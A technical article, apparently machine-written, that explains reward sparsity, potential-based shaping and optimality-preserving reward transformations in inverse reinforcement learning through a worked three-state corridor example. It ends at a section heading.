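# Is sparsity a property of the reward function? Equivalent rewards and sparsity penalties in inverse reinforcement learning

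## Rewards, optimal policies and the meanings of "sparse"

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns how to act from numerical rewards. A reward function sets the reward in each situation. Researchers call the function sparse when it is zero almost everywhere and dense when most steps give a nonzero reward. People who train agents tend to see sparse rewards as a nuisance, because an agent that rarely receives a reward has little to learn from. Sparsity looks more desirable in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and preferring sparse ones is a common way to choose among them.

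Suppose a robot has to cross a room to a door. One designer gives it a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 before that. Another gives it a positive reward for every step closer and an equal negative reward for every step back. Robots trained on these two rewards may take exactly the same path. Is sparsity then a property of the task, or only of how the designer wrote the reward?

A sparse reward and a dense one sometimes give exactly the same total. *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (2022) considers an agent that chooses a series of experiments and receives a score g for the whole series. The agent can receive the entire score at the last step, which makes the reward sparse, or it can receive the change in score at each step, which can give it a reward at every step. The score starts at zero, so the changes add up to (g₁ − 0) + (g₂ − g₁) + … + (g_T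 − g_{T−1}) = g_T, and any given series receives the same total under both schemes. This equality holds only when rewards are added without discounting, though a modified form still holds with discounting. *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) observes more generally that a sparse reward can have a denser counterpart with the same set of optimal policies.

### Decision processes and the corridor

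The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s'|s,a) for landing in state s' after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, each shrunk according to how late it comes:

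return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Write V\*(s) for the highest expected return that any policy can get from state s, and Q\*(s,a) for the expected return from taking action a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each defines the other:

Q\*(s,a) = Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γV\*(s')]

V\*(s) = max_a Q\*(s,a)

A policy is optimal if in every state it uses only actions that reach this maximum. The advantage of an action, Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s), measures how far the action falls short of the maximum, and is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. Whether a policy is optimal depends only on which advantages are zero, so many different reward functions can make the same policy optimal.

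A simple corridor illustrates most of the main points. It has three states in a row, 1, 2 and 3, and a terminal goal G to the right of 3. The actions, left and right, are deterministic, and left in state 1 leaves the agent where it is. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other move gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Move | Reward | Q\* | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
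| 1, left (stays in 1) | 0 | 0.729 | −0.081 |
| 1, right (to 2) | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 2, left (to 1) | 0 | 0.729 | −0.171 |
| 2, right (to 3) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3, left (to 2) | 0 | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| 3, right (to G) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

We calculate the numbers by working backwards. State 3 is one step from a reward of 1, so V\*(3) = 1; state 2 is one step further away, so V\*(2) = 0.9; and V\*(1) = 0.81. The optimal policy is to go right in every state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a very similar example and points out that the discount is the reason to prefer the shorter path. With γ = 1, a detour would not reduce the return, and all six advantages in the table would be zero.

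### What the reward is a function of

A count such as "one of six transitions is rewarded" depends on how the reward function is written. A reward can depend on the state alone, R(s), on the state and action, R(s,a), or on the whole transition, R(s,a,s'). Murphy obtains the second form from the third by averaging over next states, R(s,a) = Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s'). Q\* depends only on this average, so the conversion doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it can change the number of nonzero entries. For example, an action that yields 1 or −1 on a fair coin flip has two nonzero transition entries, which average to a single state-action entry of zero.

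A reward on states alone is more restrictive. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it acts from state 3, whichever action it takes. It can then step back to state 2, move to state 3 again and repeat, for a discounted return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26. Entering G from state 3 yields only 1, so the best policy never enters G. To write the intended task as a reward on states, the designer has to attach the reward to the state that the agent enters, in which case one state of four carries a reward.

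A reward function can also assign values to moves that cannot happen. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (2021) writes a sparse goal reward as R(s,a,s') = 1 if s' belongs to the goal set and 0 otherwise. For the corridor, this function has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 entries (starting state, action, landing place), and six of them equal 1. Five of the six describe impossible moves, such as jumping from state 1 straight to G, and giving them any other values would change nothing an agent could experience. The sensible convention is to count only possible transitions, which gives the figure of one in six.

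### What people count

The most literal sense of sparsity is the L0 count, the number of nonzero entries in the reward vector, which is the reward function of a finite MDP written as a list. Murphy uses this sense when he describes sparse reward as R(s,a) = 0 for almost all states and actions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses sparsity in this sense as a measure of simplicity, because rewards for a few transitions are easier to specify than rewards for all of them. At the opposite extreme, *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) considers rewards that give every state its own value. Continuous spaces have no finite list of entries to count, so one has to compare regions of space instead. For example, *MDP Playground* (2019), a testbed for learning algorithms, contrasts a reward equal to the negative squared distance from a target point with a reward that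 the agent receives only within a small radius of it.

Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, complain that many papers blame sparse rewards for the difficulty of a problem but only a handful define the term. They start from a base reward, typically zero, that most transitions give. Reward density is the share of transitions that give more than the base, and an MDP has sparse rewards if its density is above zero but far below 1. They give no threshold, so the definition can rank MDPs by density but does not separate sparse from non-sparse ones. In their worked example, a grid of 25 tiles with five actions, three of 101 moves lead into the goal, so the density is about 0.03. The formal definition covers all triples of state, action and next state, while the worked count includes only possible moves. The corridor has the same ambiguity, but the discrepancy is larger here,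 because counting all 3,125 triples would give a density of about 0.001.

Density is a fraction, so it can also change when the environment changes and the reward does not. Suppose we add a third action to the corridor, "wait", which leaves the state unchanged and gives zero reward. The number of transitions rises from six to nine, so the density drops from 1/6 to 1/9, while the L0 count stays at 1.

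Sparsity can also refer to how often an agent receives a reward, which Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, take to be its conventional meaning. This frequency depends on the agent's policy. On the optimal path from state 1, one step in three is rewarded, whereas an agent that chooses left or right with equal probability needs 12 steps on average to reach G from the same state. Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi (2023), in *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning*, base their working definition on a random agent: an environment has sparse rewards when a policy that chooses uniformly at random has a minimal chance of encountering one. The cause is usually distance, but they add that a nearby reward can be just as hard to find if it exists for only a few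 time steps. Counting rewarded states would not reveal this difficulty.

The random walker's wait also grows much faster than density falls. In a corridor of n states, the density is 1/(2n) and the average wait from the far end is n(n + 1) steps. At n = 100, the density is 1/200 and the wait is 10,100 steps, but the reward vector still has exactly one nonzero entry.

A reward function can be sparse by count and density but dense by frequency. Moving the single reward of 1 from the goal to the action "left in state 1", where the agent bumps into the wall and stays put, leaves the L0 count at 1 and the density at 1/6. But an agent that starts in state 1 and keeps pushing left now receives a reward at every step forever, for a return of 10.

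### Few features, few switches

Some authors call a reward sparse when it depends on few things, which doesn't determine how many of its entries are zero. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) studies rewards of the form r(x) = ⟨θ, x⟩, a weighted sum of d features of an option x, in which at most k of the weights θ are nonzero. The paper's example is a buyer who chooses a phone by price, camera and interface and ignores its other attributes. Under this assumption, the best achievable error with n comparisons between options is of order k log(d/k)/n instead of d/n, so fewer comparisons are needed for the same accuracy. For 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the error is roughly 46/n instead of 1,000/n, ignoring constants.

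A reward that is sparse in features may well be nonzero everywhere. If the corridor agent's reward at each step is minus its distance from G (3, 2 or 1), all six entries are nonzero, though the reward depends on one feature and ignores the colour of the walls, the hour and the state of the battery. The feature count and the L0 count are equal if each feature is an indicator of a single transition, so that every entry of the reward vector has its own weight. In general, sparsity in features depends on the list of features someone has chosen beforehand.

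Unlike the entry counts, this kind of sparsity has the advantage that, under suitable conditions, it carries over from the reward to the behaviour. Zhou (2024), in *Reward-Relevance-Filtered Linear Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assumes that the reward depends on a few components of the state and that the other components never influence those few. The optimal policy and Q\* then depend on the same few components. Zhou's example is a boat steered from camera images. Predicting the next image in full would require modelling the boat's ripples, but the best policy can ignore them because they affect neither the steering nor the reward.

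Sparsity can also refer to changes in the reward over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows the reward function to change between time steps and looks for an explanation of the observed behaviour with few changes, so the difference r_{t+1} − r_t should be mostly zero. A reward function that gives a reward of 5 for every move at every time step is perfectly sparse in this sense.

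### Four rewards for one corridor

Each of the four rewards below makes "always go right" the unique optimal policy in the corridor with γ = 0.9. The progress reward is the second designer's scheme from the opening example. Density is relative to a base of zero.

| Reward | Nonzero entries | Density | Steps with nonzero reward from 1 to G | States where the immediate reward favours right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
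| Arrival: 1 for entering G | 1 of 6 | 1/6 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| Progress: 1 for a step right, −1 for a step left, 0 for staying put | 5 of 6 | 3/6 | 3 of 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Step cost: −1 for every move | 6 of 6 | 0 | 3 of 3 | none |
| Left penalty: −1 for choosing left | 3 of 6 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |

Without the progress reward's penalty for stepping back, an agent in state 3 could collect 1 each time it stepped back to state 2 and returned, so reaching the goal would again be suboptimal.

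Every entry of the step cost is nonzero, so by the L0 count it is as dense as a reward can be. By Molinghen and Lenaerts's definition, its density is zero whether the base is 0 or −1, because no move has a reward above the base. Relative to a base of −1, no entry deviates, which would make it the sparsest reward in the table. The base still can't be discarded, because subtracting it leaves zero everywhere, and then walking left for ever is as good as walking right. In a task that can end, a constant reward per step is an incentive to finish or to linger, depending on its sign.

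The last column is based on an idea from Malegaonkar and colleagues, who call a reward potentially sparse if potential shaping could increase the total reward collected by an agent that considers only the immediate reward and breaks ties at random. Potential shaping adds a term, built from a function of the state, that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They developed the idea for agents that see only part of their surroundings, but the corridor is a simple special case. The arrival reward is potentially sparse because both actions give zero reward in states 1 and 2, so the short-sighted agent chooses between them at random. The step cost is also potentially sparse, even though all six of its entries are nonzero. The left penalty is not potentially sparse, because it ranks the two actions correctly in every state, even though an agent on the optimal path never receives a nonzero reward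 from it.

Inverse reinforcement learning mostly uses the L0 count (the first of these columns) or the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), which is far easier to minimise. Four rewards that all make the same walk optimal have L0 counts of 1, 3, 5 and 6.

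## Changes to a reward that keep the optimal policy

Multiplying every reward by 2 doubles every return, so the best action stays the best. Adding something to a reward can change the optimal policy. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle that has to reach a goal, with a reward of −1 for each step and 100 for arrival, without discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward followed by a step back now earns (3 − 1) − 1 = 1, so the bicycle can earn more by riding back and forth forever than by arriving. Klassen quotes a practical example from a 1998 paper by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20–50 metres.

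Deducting 3 for each step back would remove the net reward from going round the loop. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) generalised this repair into a theorem about which additions to a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged.

### The potential-shaping theorem

Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, with Φ = 0 at terminal states. This function is the potential. Potential shaping changes the reward of each transition to

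R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The theorem is that R and R' have exactly the same optimal policies, for every reward R, every potential Φ and all transition probabilities.

To see why, add up the extra terms along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each one as usual:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γ^{T−1}(γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})) = γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. If the path ends in a terminal state, Φ(s_T) is zero. If it never ends, γ^T goes to zero. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent doesn't control where it starts. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to a conservative force field in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points doesn't depend on the route.

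The same argument applies to an agent that starts in state s with action a. Whatever it does afterwards, its return falls by Φ(s), so

Q\*'(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s)

Klassen derives this directly from the equation that defines Q\*. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the sum:

Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s) = Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max_{a'} (Q\*(s',a') − Φ(s'))]

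The first three terms in the bracket add up to the shaped reward R'. The function Q\* − Φ therefore satisfies the defining equation for R', which has only one solution when γ is below 1.

All actions in a state lose the same amount of value, Φ(s), so their ranking and advantages stay the same. Suboptimal policies shift by the same amount, so a policy that falls short of the optimum by some margin under R falls short by the same margin under R', as the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out. The notes trace the idea to Porteus, who proved a similar result in 1975 under the name "transformation method".

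The optimal policy can change if Φ violates these conditions. In the corridor, suppose Φ(G) = −2 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. Entering G then gives a reward of 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, so the agent does better by staying in the corridor forever and getting 0.

The added term must also use the agent's own discount factor. The corridor's progress reward (1 for a step right, −1 for a step left, 0 for staying put) equals Φ(s') − Φ(s), where Φ is minus the distance to G. With γ = 1 this would be a shaping term, and every route from state 1 to G would earn 3. For an agent with γ = 0.9 it is not a shaping term, and going right becomes the only optimal policy because early gains count for more than late ones.

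With infinitely many states, the potential also has to be bounded, which it always is in a finite MDP. Jenner and colleagues consider an agent on the line of whole numbers that starts at 0 and can only move outwards. Any reward is then a shaping term for some potential. For example, a reward of 1 for each step on the right-hand side and 0 on the left comes from a potential that grows roughly like 1/γⁿ with the distance n from 0 on the right. The leftover term γ^TΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish there as T grows. With γ = 0.9, going right earns 10 and going left earns 0.

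### Dense equivalents of the corridor

The arrival reward in the corridor has one nonzero entry out of six. The table shows how it changes under two potentials, the negative distance to G (−3, −2 and −1 in states 1, 2 and 3) and V\* (0.81, 0.9 and 1).

| Move | Arrival reward | Shaped with Φ = −distance | Shaped with Φ = V\* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, right (to 2) | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2, right (to 3) | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
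| 3, right (to G) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, left (stays in 1) | 0 | 0.3 | −0.081 |
| 2, left (to 1) | 0 | −0.7 | −0.171 |
| 3, left (to 2) | 0 | −0.8 | −0.19 |

For example, the step from 1 to 2 under the distance potential earns 0 + 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2. All six entries are now nonzero. In state 1, Q\* rises from 0.81 to 3.81 for right and from 0.729 to 3.729 for left, so left is still worse by 0.081.

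With Φ = V\*, each entry equals the advantage of the move, so the reward is zero on the optimal path and negative off it, with three nonzero entries. In general, averaging R(s,a,s') + γV\*(s') − V\*(s) over next states gives the advantage, Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s). The best achievable return from every state becomes zero, and the agent can find the optimal policy from the immediate reward alone.

Shaping usually makes every reward entry nonzero. Each shaped entry is zero only if the potential satisfies a particular equation, so a potential chosen at random makes all six entries nonzero with probability 1. (If γ were 1, the exception would be bumping into the wall, which leaves the state unchanged, so shaping could not alter its reward.) Even a small potential can make all six nonzero. Setting Φ to minus one thousandth of the distance changes no entry by more than 0.0012 but raises the L0 count from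 1 to 6. Shaping the new reward with −Φ restores the original.

Rewards that differ only by shaping can therefore have very different L0 counts, even though they give every action the same advantage. An agent can also learn faster from one than from another. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that shaping has the same effect on learning as a change in the agent's initial Q-values.

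### What the "only if" half means

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If adding a term F(s,a,s') to a reward R leaves the optimal policies unchanged for every R and all transition probabilities, then F is a potential-shaping term.

The idea behind it is fairly simple. If R is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal. A safe F must keep it that way, so the return from F alone has to be the same whatever the agent does. Write −Φ(s) for this return from state s. For a move from s to s', the return from s is the immediate F plus the discounted return from s':

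−Φ(s) = F(s,a,s') − γΦ(s')

Rearranging gives F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is potential shaping. When an action's outcome is random, the argument determines only the average of F over next states. Determining its value for each next state requires considering different transition probabilities.

The original proof assumed that any state might lead to any other. This is a strong assumption, since a designer usually knows something about the environment. For example, a designer who doesn't know where the walls are in a grid world still knows that the agent can't teleport. Jenner and colleagues showed that the converse still holds under a much weaker condition: whenever a state can lead to two different next states, there are two different actions that could lead to them, one to each. The corridor satisfies this condition, so even a designer who knows exactly how it works has no other term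 that is safe for every reward.

Two rewards can have the same optimal policies even when no combination of potential shaping and rescaling turns one into the other. People sometimes think the converse rules this out, but it applies only to terms that preserve the optimal policies of every reward they are added to.

The four corridor rewards from the previous section share a unique optimal policy. Shaping leaves advantages unchanged, so we can compare the advantages of the left moves to check whether two of these rewards differ only by shaping.

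| Reward | Left in 1 | Left in 2 | Left in 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival | −0.081 | −0.171 | −0.19 |
| Step cost | −0.729 | −1.539 | −1.71 |
| Progress | −0.271 | −0.461 | −0.29 |
| Left penalty | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The advantages under the step cost are nine times those under the arrival reward, because the step cost is a shaped version of a reward of 9 for entering G, with Φ = 10 in states 1, 2 and 3. Each move that doesn't enter G then earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the final move earns 9 − 10 = −1. The advantages in the other two rows are not multiples of those in the first, so no combination of shaping and scaling turns the arrival reward into the progress reward or the left penalty.

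Adding −1 for each left move and −1 for entering G converts the arrival reward into the left penalty and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But adding the same term to a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal, makes "always go right" the only optimal policy.

Jenner and colleagues also give a test that doesn't require computing any values. A shaping term must give the same discounted total on any two two-step routes with the same start and end. From state 2, the agent can go right and then left, or left and then right, and return to state 2. The progress reward gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for the first route and −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 for the second. The arrival reward is zero on all four moves, so adding a shaping term to a multiple of it can't produce this difference. In the corridor, a term can pass the test without being a shaping term, because paths that go from state 3 to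 state 2 and from state 3 to G can't meet one step later. Passing the test is enough to show that a term is a shaping term if any two moves from the same state can be followed by moves to a common state.

### Adding a constant

Adding a constant c to every reward can change the optimal policy, because an agent collects rewards step by step and the constant adds more to a long episode than to a short one. This differs from utility theory, where adding the same constant to the value of every outcome changes no decision.

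In the corridor, suppose all six moves earn an extra c. From state 3, entering G earns 1 + c and ends the episode, while staying in the corridor forever earns c + 0.9c + 0.81c + … = 10c. Staying is better if 10c > 1 + c, or c > 1/9. The threshold is the same in the other states, where going straight to G earns 0.9 + 1.9c from state 2 and 0.81 + 2.71c from state 1. At c = 1/9, all six actions are optimal. Above 1/9, the optimal policies are those that turn back at state 3 and so never enter G. Below 1/9, including all negative values, going right remains the unique optimal policy.

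Without a terminal state, adding the constant would not change the optimal policy, because it would be a shaping term with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. Here it is not a shaping term, because the terminal state's potential has to be zero. Setting Φ = −10c in states 1, 2 and 3 and Φ = 0 at G adds c to five of the moves and 10c to the move into G. The larger addition makes up for the bonuses the agent gives up by finishing. With c = 1, the reward is 11 for entering G and 1 for every other move, and going right is still optimal.

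### Moving reward between outcomes

When actions have random outcomes, one can also move reward from one outcome to another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) uses the term S'-redistribution for any change that keeps the average reward of each state-action pair the same. Such a change leaves Q\* the same, because Q\* depends on the reward only through these averages.

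Suppose the corridor floor is slippery at state 3, so that going right enters G with probability 0.8 and leaves the agent in state 3 with probability 0.2. A reward of 1 for entering G and 0 for slipping gives an expected reward of 0.8. A reward of 0 for entering G and 4 for slipping also gives 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. A reward of 0.8 for both outcomes gives the same expected reward, but has two nonzero entries instead of one. All three give the same Q\* and the same optimal policies.

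The two rewards are no longer equivalent if someone dries the floor. Going right always succeeds on a dry floor, and an agent with the second reward receives nothing for reaching the goal. S'-redistribution preserves the optimal policy only for the transition probabilities used to compute the averages.

Shaping doesn't have this limitation, provided that one writes it on transitions. *Reward Shaping* gives the equivalent for a reward on state-action pairs:

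R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s)

This formula contains the transition probabilities. It has the same effect as shaping on transitions as long as those probabilities stay the same. If they change, the numbers in the table become out of date.

In the corridor, a shaping term stored as state-action bonuses can keep the agent from reaching G once the dynamics change. Suppose the designer keeps the reward of 1 for entering G and adds the shaping term for the distance potential as a table of these bonuses. Right earns an extra 1.2, 1.1 and 1 in states 1, 2 and 3, and left earns 0.3, −0.7 and −0.8. If the controls are then swapped, so that "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right, an agent in state 1 can press "right" forever, bump into the wall and collect 1.2 each time, for a return of 12. Walking to G earns 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.81 × (1 − 0.8), or about −0.17. If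 the shaping term is defined on transitions instead, the bonus depends on where the agent lands, and the agent still walks to G.

### The hierarchy of changes

Skalse and colleagues arrange these changes by inclusion. The most permissive category consists of every change that keeps the best actions best for fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor. They call these changes optimality-preserving. A reward R₂ results from such a change to R₁ if there is a function Ψ of the state such that

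Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) [R₂(s,a,s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Ψ acts as the new V\*. The condition amounts to a recipe for constructing every reward with the same optimal policies. Choose any values Ψ for the states, set the reward of each optimal action so that the two sides are equal, and give every other action any smaller reward. With Ψ = 0 everywhere and a shortfall of 1 for each nonoptimal action, the recipe gives the left penalty.

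| Change | What it preserves | What has to stay fixed | Can it change the L0 count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the rewards of impossible transitions | Every return an agent can receive | Which transitions are impossible | Not if one counts only possible transitions |
| S'-redistribution | Q\*, and the expected return of every policy | Transition probabilities | Yes, if outcomes are random |
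| Potential shaping | All advantages, and the ranking of policies by expected return | Discount factor | Yes |
| Adding a constant to every step | The same as shaping, if there are no terminal states | Nothing | Yes |
| Positive scaling | The ranking of policies by expected return | Nothing | No |
| Any optimality-preserving change | The set of optimal policies | Transition probabilities and discount factor | Yes |

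Changing impossible transitions is a special case of S'-redistribution. S'-redistribution, potential shaping and positive scaling are all special cases of optimality-preserving changes. Equivalence can therefore be defined more or less strictly. Rewards with the same Q\* have the same advantages, and rewards with the same advantages have the same optimal policies, but neither converse holds.

The rankings in the table compare policies that start from the same distribution of states, so shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state. If Φ has the same value k in every possible starting state, shaping also lowers the return of every complete path by k. Skalse and colleagues show that shaping with this restriction is the analogue of adding a constant in utility theory. They also show that a change to the reward preserves all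 preferences between lotteries over paths only if it combines this kind of shaping, positive scaling, and arbitrary changes to the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach.

Shaping and scaling also affect maximum-entropy policies differently. A maximum-entropy policy maximises reward plus a bonus for the randomness of its actions. Shaping leaves this policy unchanged, but scaling the reward by 10 normally makes it less random, because the bonus is then smaller relative to the reward.

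The looser relation allows far more rewards. The corridor's reward vector has six entries, so we can think of it as a point in six-dimensional space. Shaping offers a choice of three numbers, Φ(1), Φ(2) and Φ(3), and scaling offers a fourth. Optimality-preserving changes offer six: three values of Ψ and three shortfalls, which only have to be positive. The rewards that make "always go right" uniquely optimal therefore fill a solid region of the space, whereas the shaped versions of the arrival reward form a three-dimensional slice through it. For example, one can change each entry of the arrival reward by up to 0.004 in either direction, independently of the others, without changing the optimal policy. (Such changes alter each Q\* by at most 0.04, and the smallest gap between right and left is 0.081.)

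Preserving the zeros of a reward doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues define a zero-preserving monotonic transformation as one that keeps the order of all the rewards and keeps zeros at zero. Such a transformation can't change the L0 count. Suppose that entering G earns 1 and bumping into the wall earns 0.05. Bumping for ever is worth 0.5, less than the 0.81 for walking to G from state 1. Raising 0.05 to 0.5 keeps the order and the zeros, but bumping for ever is now worth 5, so the agent stays at the wall.

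Researchers have also extended shaping to potentials that change over time and to potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. Jenner and colleagues derive both extensions from their framework. With an action-dependent potential, Q\* falls by Φ(s,a), which can differ between actions in the same state, so the agent must add the potential back before comparing actions.

### Paying at the end or along the way

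*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) defines two decision processes as return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and each policy has the same expected return in both, measured from the start of an episode. Return-equivalent processes therefore have the same optimal policies. "Optimal" here means maximizing the expected return from the start, so a policy can be optimal regardless of what it would do in states it never visits.

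The simplest way to get a return-equivalent reward is to move reward between the steps of each episode without changing the total. This works when episodes are finite and undiscounted. A reward given only at the end therefore has the same optimal policies as one spread over the steps, if the two add up to the same amount in every episode.

Delaying all the rewards until the end is difficult because the final reward may depend on what happened earlier. Suppose an agent can reach a hall through either of two rooms, one of which gives a reward of −2, and then leaves through a door that gives a reward of 10. To delay all the rewards, the door has to give 8 to an agent that came through the room with the penalty and 10 to one that didn't. But both agents make the same move from the same state, so any reward function R(s,a,s') gives them the same reward. If the door gives 9 in both cases, the agent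 no longer has any reason to avoid the room with the penalty.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues solve this by adding the running total of rewards to the state. The hall becomes two states, "hall, 2 received so far" and "hall, nothing received so far", and the reward at the door can be set correctly for each. They prove that the optimal policies stay the same, and that Q\* in the enlarged process equals the original Q\* plus the running total. The total is the same for every action the agent can take next, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

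This is potential shaping again, with the potential Φ = −ρ on the enlarged states, where ρ is the running total. A step with reward r raises the total from ρ to ρ + r, so its shaped reward is r − (ρ + r) + ρ = 0. The last step leads to a terminal state, where the potential is zero, so its shaped reward is r + ρ, the sum of all the rewards. With discounting, the same method works if the total is also divided by γ at each step, so that it goes from ρ to (ρ + r)/γ.

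The extra memory can make the reward vector much less sparse. Suppose there are ten such choices in a row, with tolls of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the final door pays 2,000. If the tolls are charged along the way, the reward has 11 nonzero entries, ten for the tolls and one for the door. Delaying all reward until the end gives the agent only one reward per episode, but it raises the L0 count from 11 to 1,024, because each combination of tolls adds up to a different total and needs its own final payment.

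Sometimes no memory is necessary because the state already determines the running total. Without discounting, the corridor's progress reward adds up to 3 on every path from state 1 to G, so for episodes that reach the goal, a single reward of 3 on arrival can replace it.

RUDDER itself works in the opposite direction, turning a reward at the end into rewards along the way. In the paper's ideal redistribution, the expected future reward is always zero, so each step's reward reflects the full consequences of the action. That reward equals the change in the expected original final reward since the previous step. It depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP reward generally can't achieve the ideal. In practice, a neural network predicts the original final reward, and its predictions may be wrong. An additional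 reward at the end makes up the difference between the rewards already given and the true total, so even a poor redistribution has the same optimal policies.

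## Finding the sparsest equivalent of a dense reward

Almost any potential makes a sparse reward dense, but only some dense rewards have a sparse equivalent. The corridor's step cost (−1 for every move) has one because it is a shaped version of a reward of 9 for entering G. Undoing the shaping reduces its six nonzero entries to one. The left penalty (−1 for choosing left) has only three nonzero entries, but no potential can reduce them to one.

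Finding the sparsest equivalent of a reward under potential shaping means choosing Φ to minimise the L0 count of the shaped reward.

### How many entries shaping can remove

Take a reward on state-action pairs, with |S| non-terminal states and |A| actions in each. The potential offers one free number per state, and setting an entry to zero imposes one linear equation on those numbers:

R(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s) = 0

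If we pick one action in each state, the resulting |S| equations always have a solution. The chosen actions form a policy, and the equations define its value function, the expected return from each state. Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026), in *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, recall that shaping with this value function replaces each reward with the action's advantage relative to the policy, which is zero for the actions the policy uses. Shaping with Φ = V\* is the special case in which the policy is optimal. Mustafin, Olshevsky and colleagues (2024), in *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers*, call the resulting MDP normal. They solve MDPs by adjusting the rewards step by step towards this form, in which the best action is the one with reward zero.

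Shaping can therefore always set |S| entries to zero. For most rewards it can't do better, because |S| + 1 equations in |S| unknowns have a common solution only if the rewards happen to satisfy an extra condition. In the corridor, for instance, setting all three right moves to zero determines Φ completely. The entry for left in state 3 then vanishes only if

R(3,left) + 0.9 R(2,right) = 0.19 R(3,right)

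A reward with entries drawn at random satisfies this with probability zero. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six entries, each with a condition of its own, and a random reward violates all of them with probability 1. A generic reward thus keeps

|S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1)

nonzero entries in its sparsest form. In the corridor that makes three. The saving shrinks as the number of actions grows: with five actions per state, shaping removes only a fifth of the entries.

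Rewards rarely have a much sparser equivalent. Suppose there are 100 states with five actions each, so that the reward vector has 500 entries. A reward that has an equivalent with ten nonzero entries is determined by the positions of those entries, their values, and a potential. The ten values and the potential's 100 entries give 110 continuous parameters, far too few to cover a 500-dimensional space.

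We can find the minimum for each of the four corridor rewards by checking which sets of equations have a common solution.

| Reward | Its own L0 count | Smallest count in its shaping class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival: 1 for entering G | 1 | 1 |
| Step cost: −1 for every move | 6 | 1 |
| Progress: 1 right, −1 left, 0 for staying put | 5 | 3 |
| Left penalty: −1 for choosing left | 3 | 3 |

The number in the last column is a property of the class, since every member shares it, while the number in the middle column depends on which member someone wrote down. The step cost has the highest count of the four rewards, but its class minimum ties for the lowest.

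The class minimum also depends on what counts as equivalent. All four rewards make "always go right" the only optimal policy, yet their minima under shaping are 1, 1, 3 and 3. If we instead treat all rewards with the same optimal policies as equivalent, the arrival reward is an equivalent of the other three, and the minimum is 1 in every case. (It can't be 0, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.)

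Several rewards can tie for the minimum. The left penalty's class has at least eight rewards with three nonzero entries, one for each deterministic policy. For example, shaping with Φ = −10 in all three states turns the penalty for going left into a bonus for going right, with rewards of 0 for each left move and 1, 1 and 10 for the right moves.

### The search for the exact minimum

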